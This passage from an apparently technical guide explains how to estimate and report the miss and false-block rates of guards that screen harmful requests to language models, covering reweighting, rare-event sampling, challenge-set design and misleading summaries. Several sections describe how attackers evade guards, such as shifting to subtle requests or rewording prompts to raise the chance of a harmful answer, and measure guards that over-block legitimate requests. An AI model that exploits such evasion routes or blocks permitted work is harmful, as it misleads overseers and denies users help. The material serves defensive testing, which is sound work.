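Suppose the 360 blatant and 40 subtle requests are the calibration set and 70% of harmful requests in deployment are subtle. Each subtle request then has a weight of 7 (70%/10%), and each blatant one has a weight of 1/3 (30%/90%). The calibration requests have a total weight of 400, and a new subtle request raises it to 407. A 5% limit allows misses with a total weight of 20.35. The new request takes up 7 of that, and the remaining 13.35 allows only one missed subtle calibration request, along with up to 19 blatant ones. A 1% limit allows only 4.07, which is less than the new request's own weight, so the guard has to block every subtle request whatever its score.

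The proof follows the rank argument, except that the new case is no longer equally likely to have any rank. Suppose we know all *n* + 1 requests but not which one is new. Under ordinary exchangeability, each has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the new one. After a shift, each request's chance is proportional to its density ratio, since requests more typical of deployment are more likely to have come from there. Adding up these chances over the missed requests gives the weighted rule.

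Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. They predicted intervals that should contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time when the mix of test cases was unchanged, but only 82.2% of the time when the researchers changed the mix. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with the true density ratios and to 91.0% with estimated ones.

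The results varied more between splits than they did without a shift. Ordinary conformal prediction varied almost exactly as much when its calibration set was cut down to the effective sample size, so the reduction in sample size explains the extra variation.

This was an easy test of the estimated weights because the researchers created the shift with a simple formula based on two of the data's five numerical inputs, and one of their two classifiers had the right form to recover it. The difference between a red-teamer's prompts and a real attacker's follows no such formula.

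Weighted conformal prediction also assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change, as in the blatant and subtle example. Weighting therefore cannot correct for a change in the policy on what counts as harmful.

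### Bounds for non-exchangeable data

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach, which does not require density ratios. Developers choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, giving lower weights to calibration cases that they think resemble deployment less, such as old ones. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) sets out, the error rate is then at most

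α + Σ *w̃*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *w̃*ᵢ is the weight of case *i* divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The term *d*ᵢ is the total-variation distance between the joint distribution of all the cases and the distribution after case *i* and the future case swap places. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them changes nothing, every *d*ᵢ is zero, and the ordinary guarantee holds whatever the weights.

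Suppose a developer has 200 recent calibration requests with *d* = 0.02 and 200 old ones with *d* = 0.30. Weighting all 400 equally adds 16 percentage points to the limit. Giving the old requests zero weight adds only 2 points but halves the calibration set.

The developer can use the method without knowing the distances, but needs them to calculate the bound. Anyone who uses conformal prediction on non-exchangeable data implicitly assumes that the weighted sum of distances is small. For hand-picked requests, that assumption needs as much evidence as a claim about the density ratios would.

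### Sampling from live traffic

Developers with access to deployment logs can avoid the problem of unknown ratios by choosing the inclusion probabilities themselves. They divide traffic into strata with a classifier or some other rule, review a random sample from each stratum, and weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of traffic. An inaccurate classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because every message has a known chance of selection.

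Suppose 1% of traffic is high-risk and reviewers find 50 failures in 1,000 cases from it. The other 99% is low-risk, and they find none in 1,000. The estimated failure rate for all traffic is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.05%.

However, finding no failures in the 1,000 low-risk cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3% in that stratum. Because the stratum is almost all of the traffic, it could add about 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, six times the estimate. Reviewing more high-risk cases would not lower this bound. To lower it to 0.05 points, the reviewers would need to check about 5,900 low-risk cases without finding a failure.

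The uncertainty is even greater for the miss rate, which counts only harmful requests. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 high-risk cases were harmful, that the 50 failures were harmful requests the guard missed, and that reviewers found no harmful requests in their low-risk sample. The estimated miss rate is 50/250, or 20%. But if 0.3% of low-risk traffic is harmful requests that the guard missed and that were not in the reviewers' sample, the true miss rate is about 63%.

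Markov and colleagues similarly combined random selection with selection by classifier score, but to collect training data rather than to estimate a failure rate.

### Precision and prevalence

Precision is the share of blocked requests that are actually harmful. For a guard with blocking rate *b* and false-block rate *f*, at a prevalence of π, it is

π*b* / (π*b* + (1 − π)*f*).

A guard that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones has a precision of about 99% on a test set with equal numbers of each, meaning that about 99% of its blocks are correct. If 0.1% of deployment requests are harmful, its precision falls to about 9%. For half of its blocks to be correct at that prevalence, the guard would need to block only about 0.095% of harmless requests while still blocking 95% of harmful ones.

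*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that testers of defences against deepfake fraud report precision at a stated deployment prevalence and pair attacks with matched harmless cases. For example, they might pair an impostor's urgent request for a bank transfer with a genuine one from an executive.

Matched cases show whether a guard can make the relevant distinction, but they are harder than most ordinary calls. A guard might wrongly block 10% of matched harmless calls but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the 10% rate gives a precision of about 1%, whereas the precision in deployment would be close to 49% if nearly all harmless calls there are ordinary. Estimating deployment precision therefore requires correcting the false-block rate as well as the prevalence, because both depend on the choice of cases.

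Low prevalence is hard to estimate. The guard in the first example would flag about 1.1% of traffic, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in its estimated false-block rate would be as large as the prevalence. Using imperfect graders to estimate rare failures causes the same problem.

### Multiplying benchmark failures by prevalence

Yu and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that developers convert benchmark results into expected failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate in each category by the prevalence of that category in real use:

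calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They illustrated this with Claude 3 Haiku, taking refusal rates from the AIR 2024 safety benchmark and prevalence from WildChat. The last column below is recalculated from their inputs.

| Category | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of WildChat | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
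| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper's table gives about 1,150 failures for violence and extremism and 120 for sexual content, because it swaps the prevalences of these two categories. With the swap corrected, sexual content causes about six times as many failures as violence and extremism, although the model refused it slightly more often on the benchmark.

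The proposal is a form of reweighting that treats each category as one kind of request. It assumes that the benchmark prompts in a category are as hard for the model as real users' requests in that category. If 70% of a category's benchmark prompts are subtle but only 10% of real requests are, the guard from the earlier example fails 28.3% of the time on the benchmark and 4.9% of the time in use. The calibrated frequency would then be almost six times too high, even with a perfect estimate of prevalence. If the mixes were reversed, it would be too low by the same factor.

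The benchmark and the traffic data must also define the category the same way. A count of sexual content in WildChat may include fiction that would not be considered harmful under the benchmark. Multiplying the two numbers would then combine the failure rate for one group of requests with the frequency of another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they aim to show differences in orders of magnitude. The method is reasonable for that purpose here, because the categories differ in prevalence by a factor of 100, but it cannot support a claim about a limit such as 1%.

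They also extend the calculation to estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year. This estimate should include the share of queries that try to bypass the model's rules to obtain copyrighted material. They had no data on this, so they used the share that try to bypass the rules for any purpose, about 1%. If only one in a hundred of those concerned copyright, the estimate would fall to about $100.

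Multiplying by exposure can change what a comparison measures. Yu and colleagues estimated how much harm chatbots might cause when teenagers talk to them about suicide attempts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The difference mostly reflects the number of users, since ChatGPT had an estimated 59% of these users and Claude had 3%. The estimates are useful for deciding where an improvement would help the most people, but they do not show that one model is safer to talk to.

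### Importance sampling for rare failures

When a failure is too rare to appear in a random sample, researchers can sample from a distribution in which it is more common and then correct for the change. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same identity as reweighting, but the researchers design the sampling distribution, so they can often calculate the density ratio exactly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt. They first measured this directly with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers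 to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer.

To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model to give harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check estimates of much smaller probabilities.

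The method requires access to the model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the model that judges which answers are harmful. It also gives a probability for only one wording of one request. When another model rephrased the requests in ways not meant to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from less than one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for a hand-picked request may therefore be a poor guide even to other requests with the same meaning.

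Estimating how often rare inputs cause a failure is harder. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models would produce a particular next token when given random text from a precisely defined source. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true values but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best overall. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it did less well, but still better than ordinary sampling.

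Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often fails on the rarest outputs. If the search never finds an input that triggers the output, the estimate is zero, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. They proposed an alternative that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability can produce a one-in-a-million event. The steps use the model's internal activity instead of text.

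The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate than the strongest earlier extrapolation method on two of the three models and roughly matched it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to ignore may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

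Newer methods need less access to a model or less preparation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but devotes more of its computation to partly written answers that seem likely to lead to the failure. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs only prompts and responses, so it can test commercial models. Its estimates depended strongly on which of two reference distributions supplied the prompts, and neither gave consistently higher estimates. Better sampling can reduce the computation needed to estimate how often a rare failure occurs, but developers still need to know which prompts users will send.

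### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Developers can also use the worst results in a small test to predict the worst results in a larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, after the transformation

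ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where *p* is the elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, predicts that under fairly general conditions the highest values of ψ will rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in ψ means it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 for 10,000 and about 1.7 for 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is therefore about 2%.

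Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 72% were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, developers can use the forecast to anticipate a failure that has not yet appeared in testing.

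The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the main misuse experiments, one language model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instruction, and the researchers divided them at random into test and deployment sets. The results support extrapolation to more queries of a similar kind, but the experiments did not test extrapolation from hand-picked prompts to real users' queries. Jones and colleagues also warn that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

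### Attackers who adapt to the guard

Reweighting requires a fixed distribution of deployment requests, but attackers can change their requests in response to the guard. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are subtle, and the guard misses 40% of subtle requests and 1% of blatant ones. Developers correctly estimate an overall miss rate of 4.9%. If attackers notice that subtle requests succeed more often and switch until 70% of harmful requests are subtle, the overall miss rate rises to 28.3%, even though the guard's miss rate on each kind is unchanged.

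The developers could estimate new ratios and make the guard stricter on subtle requests, but attackers would then have a reason to switch again. The share of each kind of request depends on the guard, so ratios estimated from past traffic describe what people sent to the old guard, and no single set of ratios can correct for every way attackers might respond in the future.

For conformal prediction, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) similarly distinguishes standard covariate shift, where the deployment distribution is fixed in advance, from what it calls feedback covariate shift, where that distribution depends on the calibration data. Earlier researchers proved a weighted guarantee for one round of such feedback, but calculating the weights requires a description of how the new distribution depends on the data. Developers rarely have such a description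 of how attackers will respond to a threshold.

The bounds also become weak. If attackers can send only known kinds of request, the guard's miss rate on any mixture is at most its highest miss rate on a single kind, which is 40% in the example. This bound no longer holds if attackers find harder requests within a kind or invent a new kind. In the worst case, they send only requests that the test set did not contain, so the density ratio is unbounded and the total-variation distance is 1.

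Developers can try adaptive attacks before deployment. Rahman and colleagues report that their tool-call guard stayed within its limits under the adaptive attacks they tried, but other attackers may have more time or a better method. Reweighting is more plausible for users who aren't trying to evade the guard, such as those in distress, although their requests can also change with the model and over time.

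Another option is to update the threshold as labelled results arrive. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested such a method on medical and mathematics questions arranged in 16 adversarial orders. The method never exceeded its error target in 160 runs, but in 9 of the 16 settings it did so by answering nothing. Ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the target in at least one run in 4 settings, and a non-exchangeable conformal method did so in 12. The tests used a checker that always gave the same verdict on the same answer, and the researchers did not study imperfect graders. The researchers also fixed the order of the questions in advance, so the tests did not include an attacker who adapts each request to the system's earlier decisions.

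## Building and reporting a challenge set

The methods for estimating a deployment miss rate depend on details such as why each prompt was included and whether its annotators had already seen the guard's verdict. Developers can record these details only while they build the test set, because nobody will remember them a year later.

Official guidance covers only part of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026 to advise outside evaluators who run existing tests. It doesn't cover building new tests or testing safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on similar tests in January 2026. Much of the advice also applies to challenge sets, but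 developers have to rely on older research and individual papers for the rest.

### The claim and the kinds of case

Developers should begin by writing down the claim that the set has to support. The Network's guidance recommends settling the purpose of a test, then defining exactly what it will measure, what it leaves out, and which parts need separate measurement. For a guard, the claim might be:

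"At a threshold of 0.7, version 3 blocks single English requests for help with financial fraud, whether blunt or disguised, and allows legitimate requests on the same subjects."

This claim determines much of the design. The set needs blunt requests, disguised requests and harmless requests about fraud, but not long conversations or other languages. A different claim, such as "version 3 blocks more fraud requests than version 2", would require running both versions on the same cases, without choosing any case because version 2 missed it.

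The published report should list the risks that the challenge set does not cover, because readers may otherwise assume that the guard was tested on them and passed. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (34%) specify the risks they leave out.

The next step is to list the kinds of harm and difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, offers a way to do this. Testers draw a grid with abilities, such as understanding negation, in the rows and types of test in the columns. The three types are simple cases with a known answer, changes that should not affect the answer (such as replacing one person's name with another), and changes that should move the answer in a known direction. HateCheck, a 2021 test for hate-speech detectors, applied the same idea with 29 tests and 3,728 short texts. Eighteen of the tests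 cover kinds of hateful expression, and eleven cover harmless texts that resemble them, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Developers get a separate result for each test, so they can see which kinds of text cause a detector's errors.

A grid for a guard could have kinds of harm in the rows and features that make detection difficult in the columns. The features should be visible in the text, such as the request's length, its language and whether it names the crime. Testers' impressions of difficulty are less reliable. When Keller and colleagues estimated how hard a set of science questions was for 22 language models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Developers also should not define hard cases as those the guard misses, because its miss rate on them would then be high by definition.

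Each cell of the grid needs enough cases to estimate its own rate. To support a 5% limit with 95% confidence, a cell needs at least 59 harmful cases, so a grid of ten harms and six features would need at least 3,540. Most developers will have to merge cells or decide in advance which ones matter enough to report separately.

### Sources, records and near-duplicates

Several sources are better than one, because red-teamers, physicians and language models all have their own habits. For each case, the developers should record:

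- its source, its date, and the person or model that wrote it;
- the reason for including it, and whether any guard's verdict influenced that choice;
- the template or idea behind it;
- its inclusion probability, or a note that nobody knows it.

Suppose a red-team exercise has produced 6,000 distinct requests for help with fraud, 5,000 of them blunt and 1,000 disguised. The testers draw 200 of each kind at random. Each blunt request then has an inclusion probability of 4%, so each one drawn represents 25 in the pool. For disguised requests the probability is 20%, so each one drawn represents 5.

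If the guard misses 12 disguised requests and no blunt ones, it blocks 97% of the test set. The estimated miss rate for the whole pool is

(0 × 25 + 12 × 5) / 6,000 = 1%,

so the guard blocks about 99% of the pool. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixes of blunt and disguised requests. Neither describes deployment, because the probabilities refer only to the draw from the pool. If an expert then writes 20 extra prompts to fill a gap in the grid, those prompts have no inclusion probability, and the testers should leave them out of the estimate for the pool and report them separately.

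Testers have to remove near-duplicates before the draw. An idea that appears in the pool in ten versions has ten chances to enter the set, so its chance of selection is higher than the probability recorded for any single version. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, a study of probes as safety gates, standardised the characters in each request, changed capitals to lower case and reduced repeated spaces to one before looking for matches. He notes that this check shows only that the texts are different, and two requests with different wording may still have the same meaning. To find such pairs, testers can use software to rank pairs of requests by similarity and have a person read the closest ones.

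When testers find several versions of a request, they should keep one at random. Keeping the version that got past a guard would mean selecting cases by past failure. If they have access to the guard's training data, they should also search it for the same requests.

### Splitting the set

Some developers divide a challenge set into one part for calibrating the threshold and another for testing it. They then have to keep related requests in the same part. Suppose 400 requests consist of 100 ideas with four versions each, and the developers randomly assign 200 requests to each part. All four versions of an idea will land in the same part only about 12% of the time, so about 88 ideas will appear in both. The test will then mostly measure how the guard handles new versions of ideas that the developers used to set its threshold.

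The solution is to keep all the cases based on one idea on the same side. Each side then has closer to 50 independent cases than 200, so the developers should count ideas when they calculate a limit. Each harmful request also belongs on the same side as its harmless partner. Schwarz did this when he reset thresholds on part of his data and tested them on the rest.

Developers can also hold out an entire source, for example by calibrating on red-team requests and testing on requests written by physicians. The test then shows how one threshold performs on one new source. If the guard does badly, the threshold doesn't transfer. A good result is weaker evidence that the threshold will work elsewhere, because the next source may differ more.

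### Matched harmless cases

A matched harmless case is a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one as closely as possible. For example, a request to write a fake invoice to deceive a company's accounts department could be matched with a request to explain how an accounts department can recognise fake invoices. A guard that reacts only to the topic will block both requests.

In language testing, Gardner and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2020, called contrast sets. Experts make small changes to existing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. A model counts as consistent on a group of related examples only if it gets all of them right. XSTest, published in 2023, applied a similar approach to excessive refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts with words often associated with danger and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking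 guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a computer process.

A guard can pass XSTest and still block most legitimate work on dangerous topics. Schwarz showed this in July 2026 with probes on five language models. He built each probe from 100 blatantly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then used 100 other harmful requests to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of them. He applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to 70 matched pairs that language models had drafted and he had reviewed by hand.

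| Model that the probe reads | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Matched harmless requests blocked, of 70 | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. On XSTest, they blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts. A developer who reported the blocking rate on harmful requests with the XSTest result would seem to have an almost perfect guard.

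The probes could partly distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner. However, a harmless request about one topic often scored higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold could separate the two groups well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%.

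Other kinds of classifier trained on the same original data made the opposite error. They blocked at most 21% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on the matched pairs reduced the average of the two error rates to between 4% and 11% on the three models that Schwarz tested this way.

One of his controls suggests that the original test was so easy because vocabulary alone could separate the broad data almost perfectly. A classifier based only on which words and short phrases appeared, with no language model, had an AUC of 0.976 on the broad data. On the matched pairs, its AUC fell to 0.535, close to guessing.

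The pairs have weaknesses too. When Schwarz trained the same kind of word-based classifier on some of the pairs, its AUC on the others rose to 0.955, so the harmful and harmless halves still differed in wording. He was also the only human annotator. An automated judge agreed with 94% of his labels across all 450 pairs in the study, but it found the two requests similar in form in only 72% of pairs. The main result is too large for these problems to explain, and it changed little when Schwarz excluded the pairs on which the judge disagreed. But the exact false-block rates apply only to these 70 pairs and are not estimates for legitimate users.

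### Matching actions instead of words

For AI agents, a risky test case and its harmless twin can end in exactly the same action. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on cases where the earlier steps determine whether the final action is allowed. For example, sending a campaign draft to an outside marketing platform is routine unless the agent has already copied confidential prices into the draft. The test has 100 risky runs of this kind, each with a harmless twin, and 24 control cases whose risk is easier to see.

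The main set included only violations that could not be detected from any one action but could be detected from the overall state of the work. A violation's label also had to stay the same when the researchers reworded or reordered the steps without changing that state. This is a good example of an explicit selection rule because another team could apply it to a new case.

Cong and colleagues use the term residual risk for the share of risky runs in which a guard leaves a violation in place, which is the miss rate. They report it separately for each stratum:

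| Guard | Visible within a short run | Revealed by the action | Dependent on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 76% | 100% |
| Rules for the whole run | 17% | 50% | 92% |
| Language model as judge | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent | 8% | 17% | 39% |

The rules for each step look useful in the first column but worthless in the last. An average would hide this difference, and readers would need to know how the paper weighted the strata to interpret it. The paper reports an overall residual risk of 59% for these rules, but if 100 of the 124 runs depend on earlier steps and the rules miss all of them, the overall rate must be at least 81%. The published average must use other weights or counts, so the figures for each stratum are the ones to rely on.

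Besides residual risk, Cong and colleagues measure benign admission, the share of harmless twins that a guard allows. They report few false blocks on the 100 twins, so the better guards did not get their results by blocking everything. Their comparison of auditors, the language models that check each run for violations, shows more clearly why benign admission is worth measuring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 97% of the violations that depend on earlier steps, and GPT-4o-mini detected 96%. But Claude admitted only 82% of the harmless twins, compared with 94% for GPT-4o-mini, so it wrongly flagged three times as many.

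Before the test, developers have to set the labels and also define what counts as blocking a harmless case. Ho and colleagues point out that an extra identity check may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another. A bank might count a callback before a large transfer as normal service, while an emergency line would count any delay as a false block.

### An annotation checklist

The earlier evidence on disagreement and grading leads to six rules for labelling a challenge set.

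1. **Fix the labels before running the guard.** The written policy, the labels and the rule for partial answers should all carry a date earlier than the first run. Otherwise, the testers will be tempted to recheck only the cases that make the guard look bad.
2. **Hide the guard's decision from the annotators.** They should not see the writer's intended label either. It also helps to show the two halves of a matched pair separately and in random order, because annotators who see them together will expect one to be harmful and the other harmless. Even the order can matter. When Schwarz showed his automated judge each pair in both orders, at least one of its answers changed in 49 of 450 pairs.
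3. **Collect at least three labels per case and keep them all.** If the developers store only the majority label, nobody can later tell a unanimous case from a disputed one.
4. **Keep disputed cases and report them separately.** A guard's misses may be concentrated among them, as in the surgical videos.
5. **Have people check the grader.** If a language model decides whether an answer is a refusal, people should label a random sample of the same answers from each stratum, including answers that the grader passed. The Network's guidance likewise recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.
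6. **Apply later corrections to every case they affect.** If reviewers discover that translation requests do not violate the policy, they should relabel all translation requests, including those that the guard handled as expected, and give the set a new version number.

Few published tests follow all of these practices. In *LatentRiskBench*, two people labelled every run independently, and the automated auditor that measures residual risk agreed closely with them. Schwarz first reviewed his 70 main pairs without knowing which half of each pair was meant to be harmful or how the probes had scored them. No second person labelled the pairs, so his study has no measure of how often human reviewers would disagree.

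### Keeping a set useful over time

A fixed set lets developers compare this year's guard with last year's, but it gets less informative with age. Its cases may leak into training data, so a guard can score well because it was trained on them. The set may also saturate, meaning that the best guards all score almost perfectly, as happened with OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests. Developers can still use a saturated set to check that a new version has not lost an old ability.

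Developers can check for leakage by publishing half of the set, chosen at random by template, and keeping the other half private. Suppose a guard misses 6 of 200 public requests and 20 of 200 private ones. Because the split was random, a gap of 7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The guard has probably been trained on the public half or something very similar, so the private score is the one to report.

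Replacing the cases solves the leakage problem, but blocking rates on the old and new sets can't be compared directly. For example, an old guard might have blocked 96% of last year's set, while a new guard blocks 94% of this year's. If the old guard blocks only 90% of this year's set, the new guard is better and the set has become harder. Developers therefore need to keep the old guard in working order and run it on the new cases.

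Another approach is to build alternate forms, as in educational testing. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes these as versions of a test considered interchangeable because they measure the same things in the same way and meet the same specifications. A developer with a pool of 6,000 requests can draw two sets of 400 at the start, with the same number from each stratum, and lock one away. If the first leaks, the second can replace it, and the two should differ only by chance. The second set does not help with saturation, since it is as easy as the first. Scores on harder cases belong to a new scale, and developers should not plot them on the same graph as the old scores.

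A set of harder cases made from one guard's failures puts that guard at an unfair disadvantage. Developers can reduce this effect by taking equal numbers of failures from several guards of different design, or by having people choose cases without seeing any guard's verdict. They should also report results separately for each source of cases. If a guard does badly only on cases from its own past failures, its ranking is weak evidence of its general quality.

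Publishing a challenge set has benefits and risks that depend on its subject. Outsiders can find wrong labels and weak matches, but attackers can try the requests that a guard missed. Schwarz withholds his matched requests but publishes the scores, labels, thresholds and pair numbers, so other researchers can recompute every blocking rate but cannot check whether a particular label is correct. NIST goes further in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests volunteers' models on hidden data inside a closed environment. Its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so it does not yet test guards.

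For most guards, a reasonable compromise is to publish the selection rules, the labelling policy, the counts and a few harmless examples from each stratum, and to give independent reviewers access to the full set. Developers can publish the requests that got through once they have fixed the fault. There is much less reason to withhold anything when the test cases concern offensive language, because a leaked prompt does little damage.

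### What a report should contain

Reports should give the blocking rate and the false-block rate separately, even if they also give a combined score. Artificial Analysis compared guards in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them, and used F1 as its headline result. F1 combines the blocking rate with precision, so it depends on the share of harmful cases in the set. A guard that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, but 0.70 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts of which about 7% are toxic. Artificial Analysis also published the two rates separately, along with the exact instructions it gave each guard, which makes its comparison much easier to interpret.

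Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports NIST's draft advice to consider publishing results for individual cases beside the totals, and recommends running each task several times. A guard that misses the same 12 requests in every run has a weakness that developers can look for and repair. The cause is harder to find if the guard misses a different 12 each time.

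Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results "observed frequencies" or "empirical rates" and avoiding the word "probability", which readers may take as a prediction.

NIST may eventually provide a common format. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes draft templates for documenting datasets and models. The templates were open for comment until 16 September 2026. They would be voluntary, and NIST says the draft's requirements apply only to organisations that claim to conform to it.

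### A model report

The fraud example can now serve as a complete report. The figures are invented.

> This test measures how version 3 of the guard, at a threshold of 0.7, handles single English requests about financial fraud. It does not cover conversations, other languages or attackers who adapt to the guard. Twelve red-teamers wrote the harmful requests in March without access to the guard. After removing near-duplicates, the testers had 5,000 blunt and 1,000 disguised requests, each based on a different idea. They drew 200 of each kind at random, and two other writers wrote a matched harmless request for each of these 400. Three annotators labelled every request before the first run, without seeing the guard's decisions. All three agreed on 368 of the 400 harmful requests, and the testers used the majority label for the other 32. The guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request,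 so the testers counted those messages and did not need a grader.

| | Blunt | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 200 of 200 | 188 of 200 | 388 of 400 |
| Blocking rate | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% interval for the pool | 98% to 100% | 90% to 97% | See below |
| Matched harmless requests blocked | 18 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 78 of 400 |
| False-block rate on matched cases | 9% | 30% | 19.5% |
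| Pairs with both decisions correct | 182 of 200 | 128 of 200 | 310 of 400 |
| Misses among disputed harmful requests | 0 of 6 | 5 of 26 | 5 of 32 |

> **Interpretation.** Each interval applies to the red-team requests of that kind in the pool. The 97% total depends on the testers' decision to draw equal numbers of blunt and disguised requests, so it has no interval of its own. Weighting the results to match the pool gives an estimated blocking rate of about 99%. The guard missed 16% of the harmful requests with disputed labels and 2% of the others. These results do not guarantee anything about the guard's miss rate in deployment.

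Someone could summarise the same test like this:

> "Our guard stops 97% of fraud attempts. We tested it on 800 real-world attacks, all checked by experts. We can guarantee with 95% confidence that it will miss fewer than 5%. Last year's version scored only 93%."

Every number in this summary has some basis in the developer's records, but almost every phrase misleads:

| Phrase | Fault |
|---|---|
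| "stops 97% of fraud attempts" | The guard blocked 388 of 400 selected requests. The 97% depends on the equal numbers of blunt and disguised requests, and all 12 misses were disguised. |
| "800 real-world attacks" | Half of the requests were harmless, and red-teamers wrote the other half. |
| "all checked by experts" | The summary omits the 32 disputed labels, which account for 5 of the 12 misses. |
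| "guarantee with 95% confidence" | The binomial bound for 12 misses in 400 is 4.8%, but it would apply to deployment only if the requests were a random sample of harmful requests there. |
| "Last year's version scored only 93%" | The old version took a different test, and nobody ran it on the new cases. |
| No false-block rate | The guard also blocked 78 of 400 legitimate requests about fraud. |

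### A separate sample for claims about frequency

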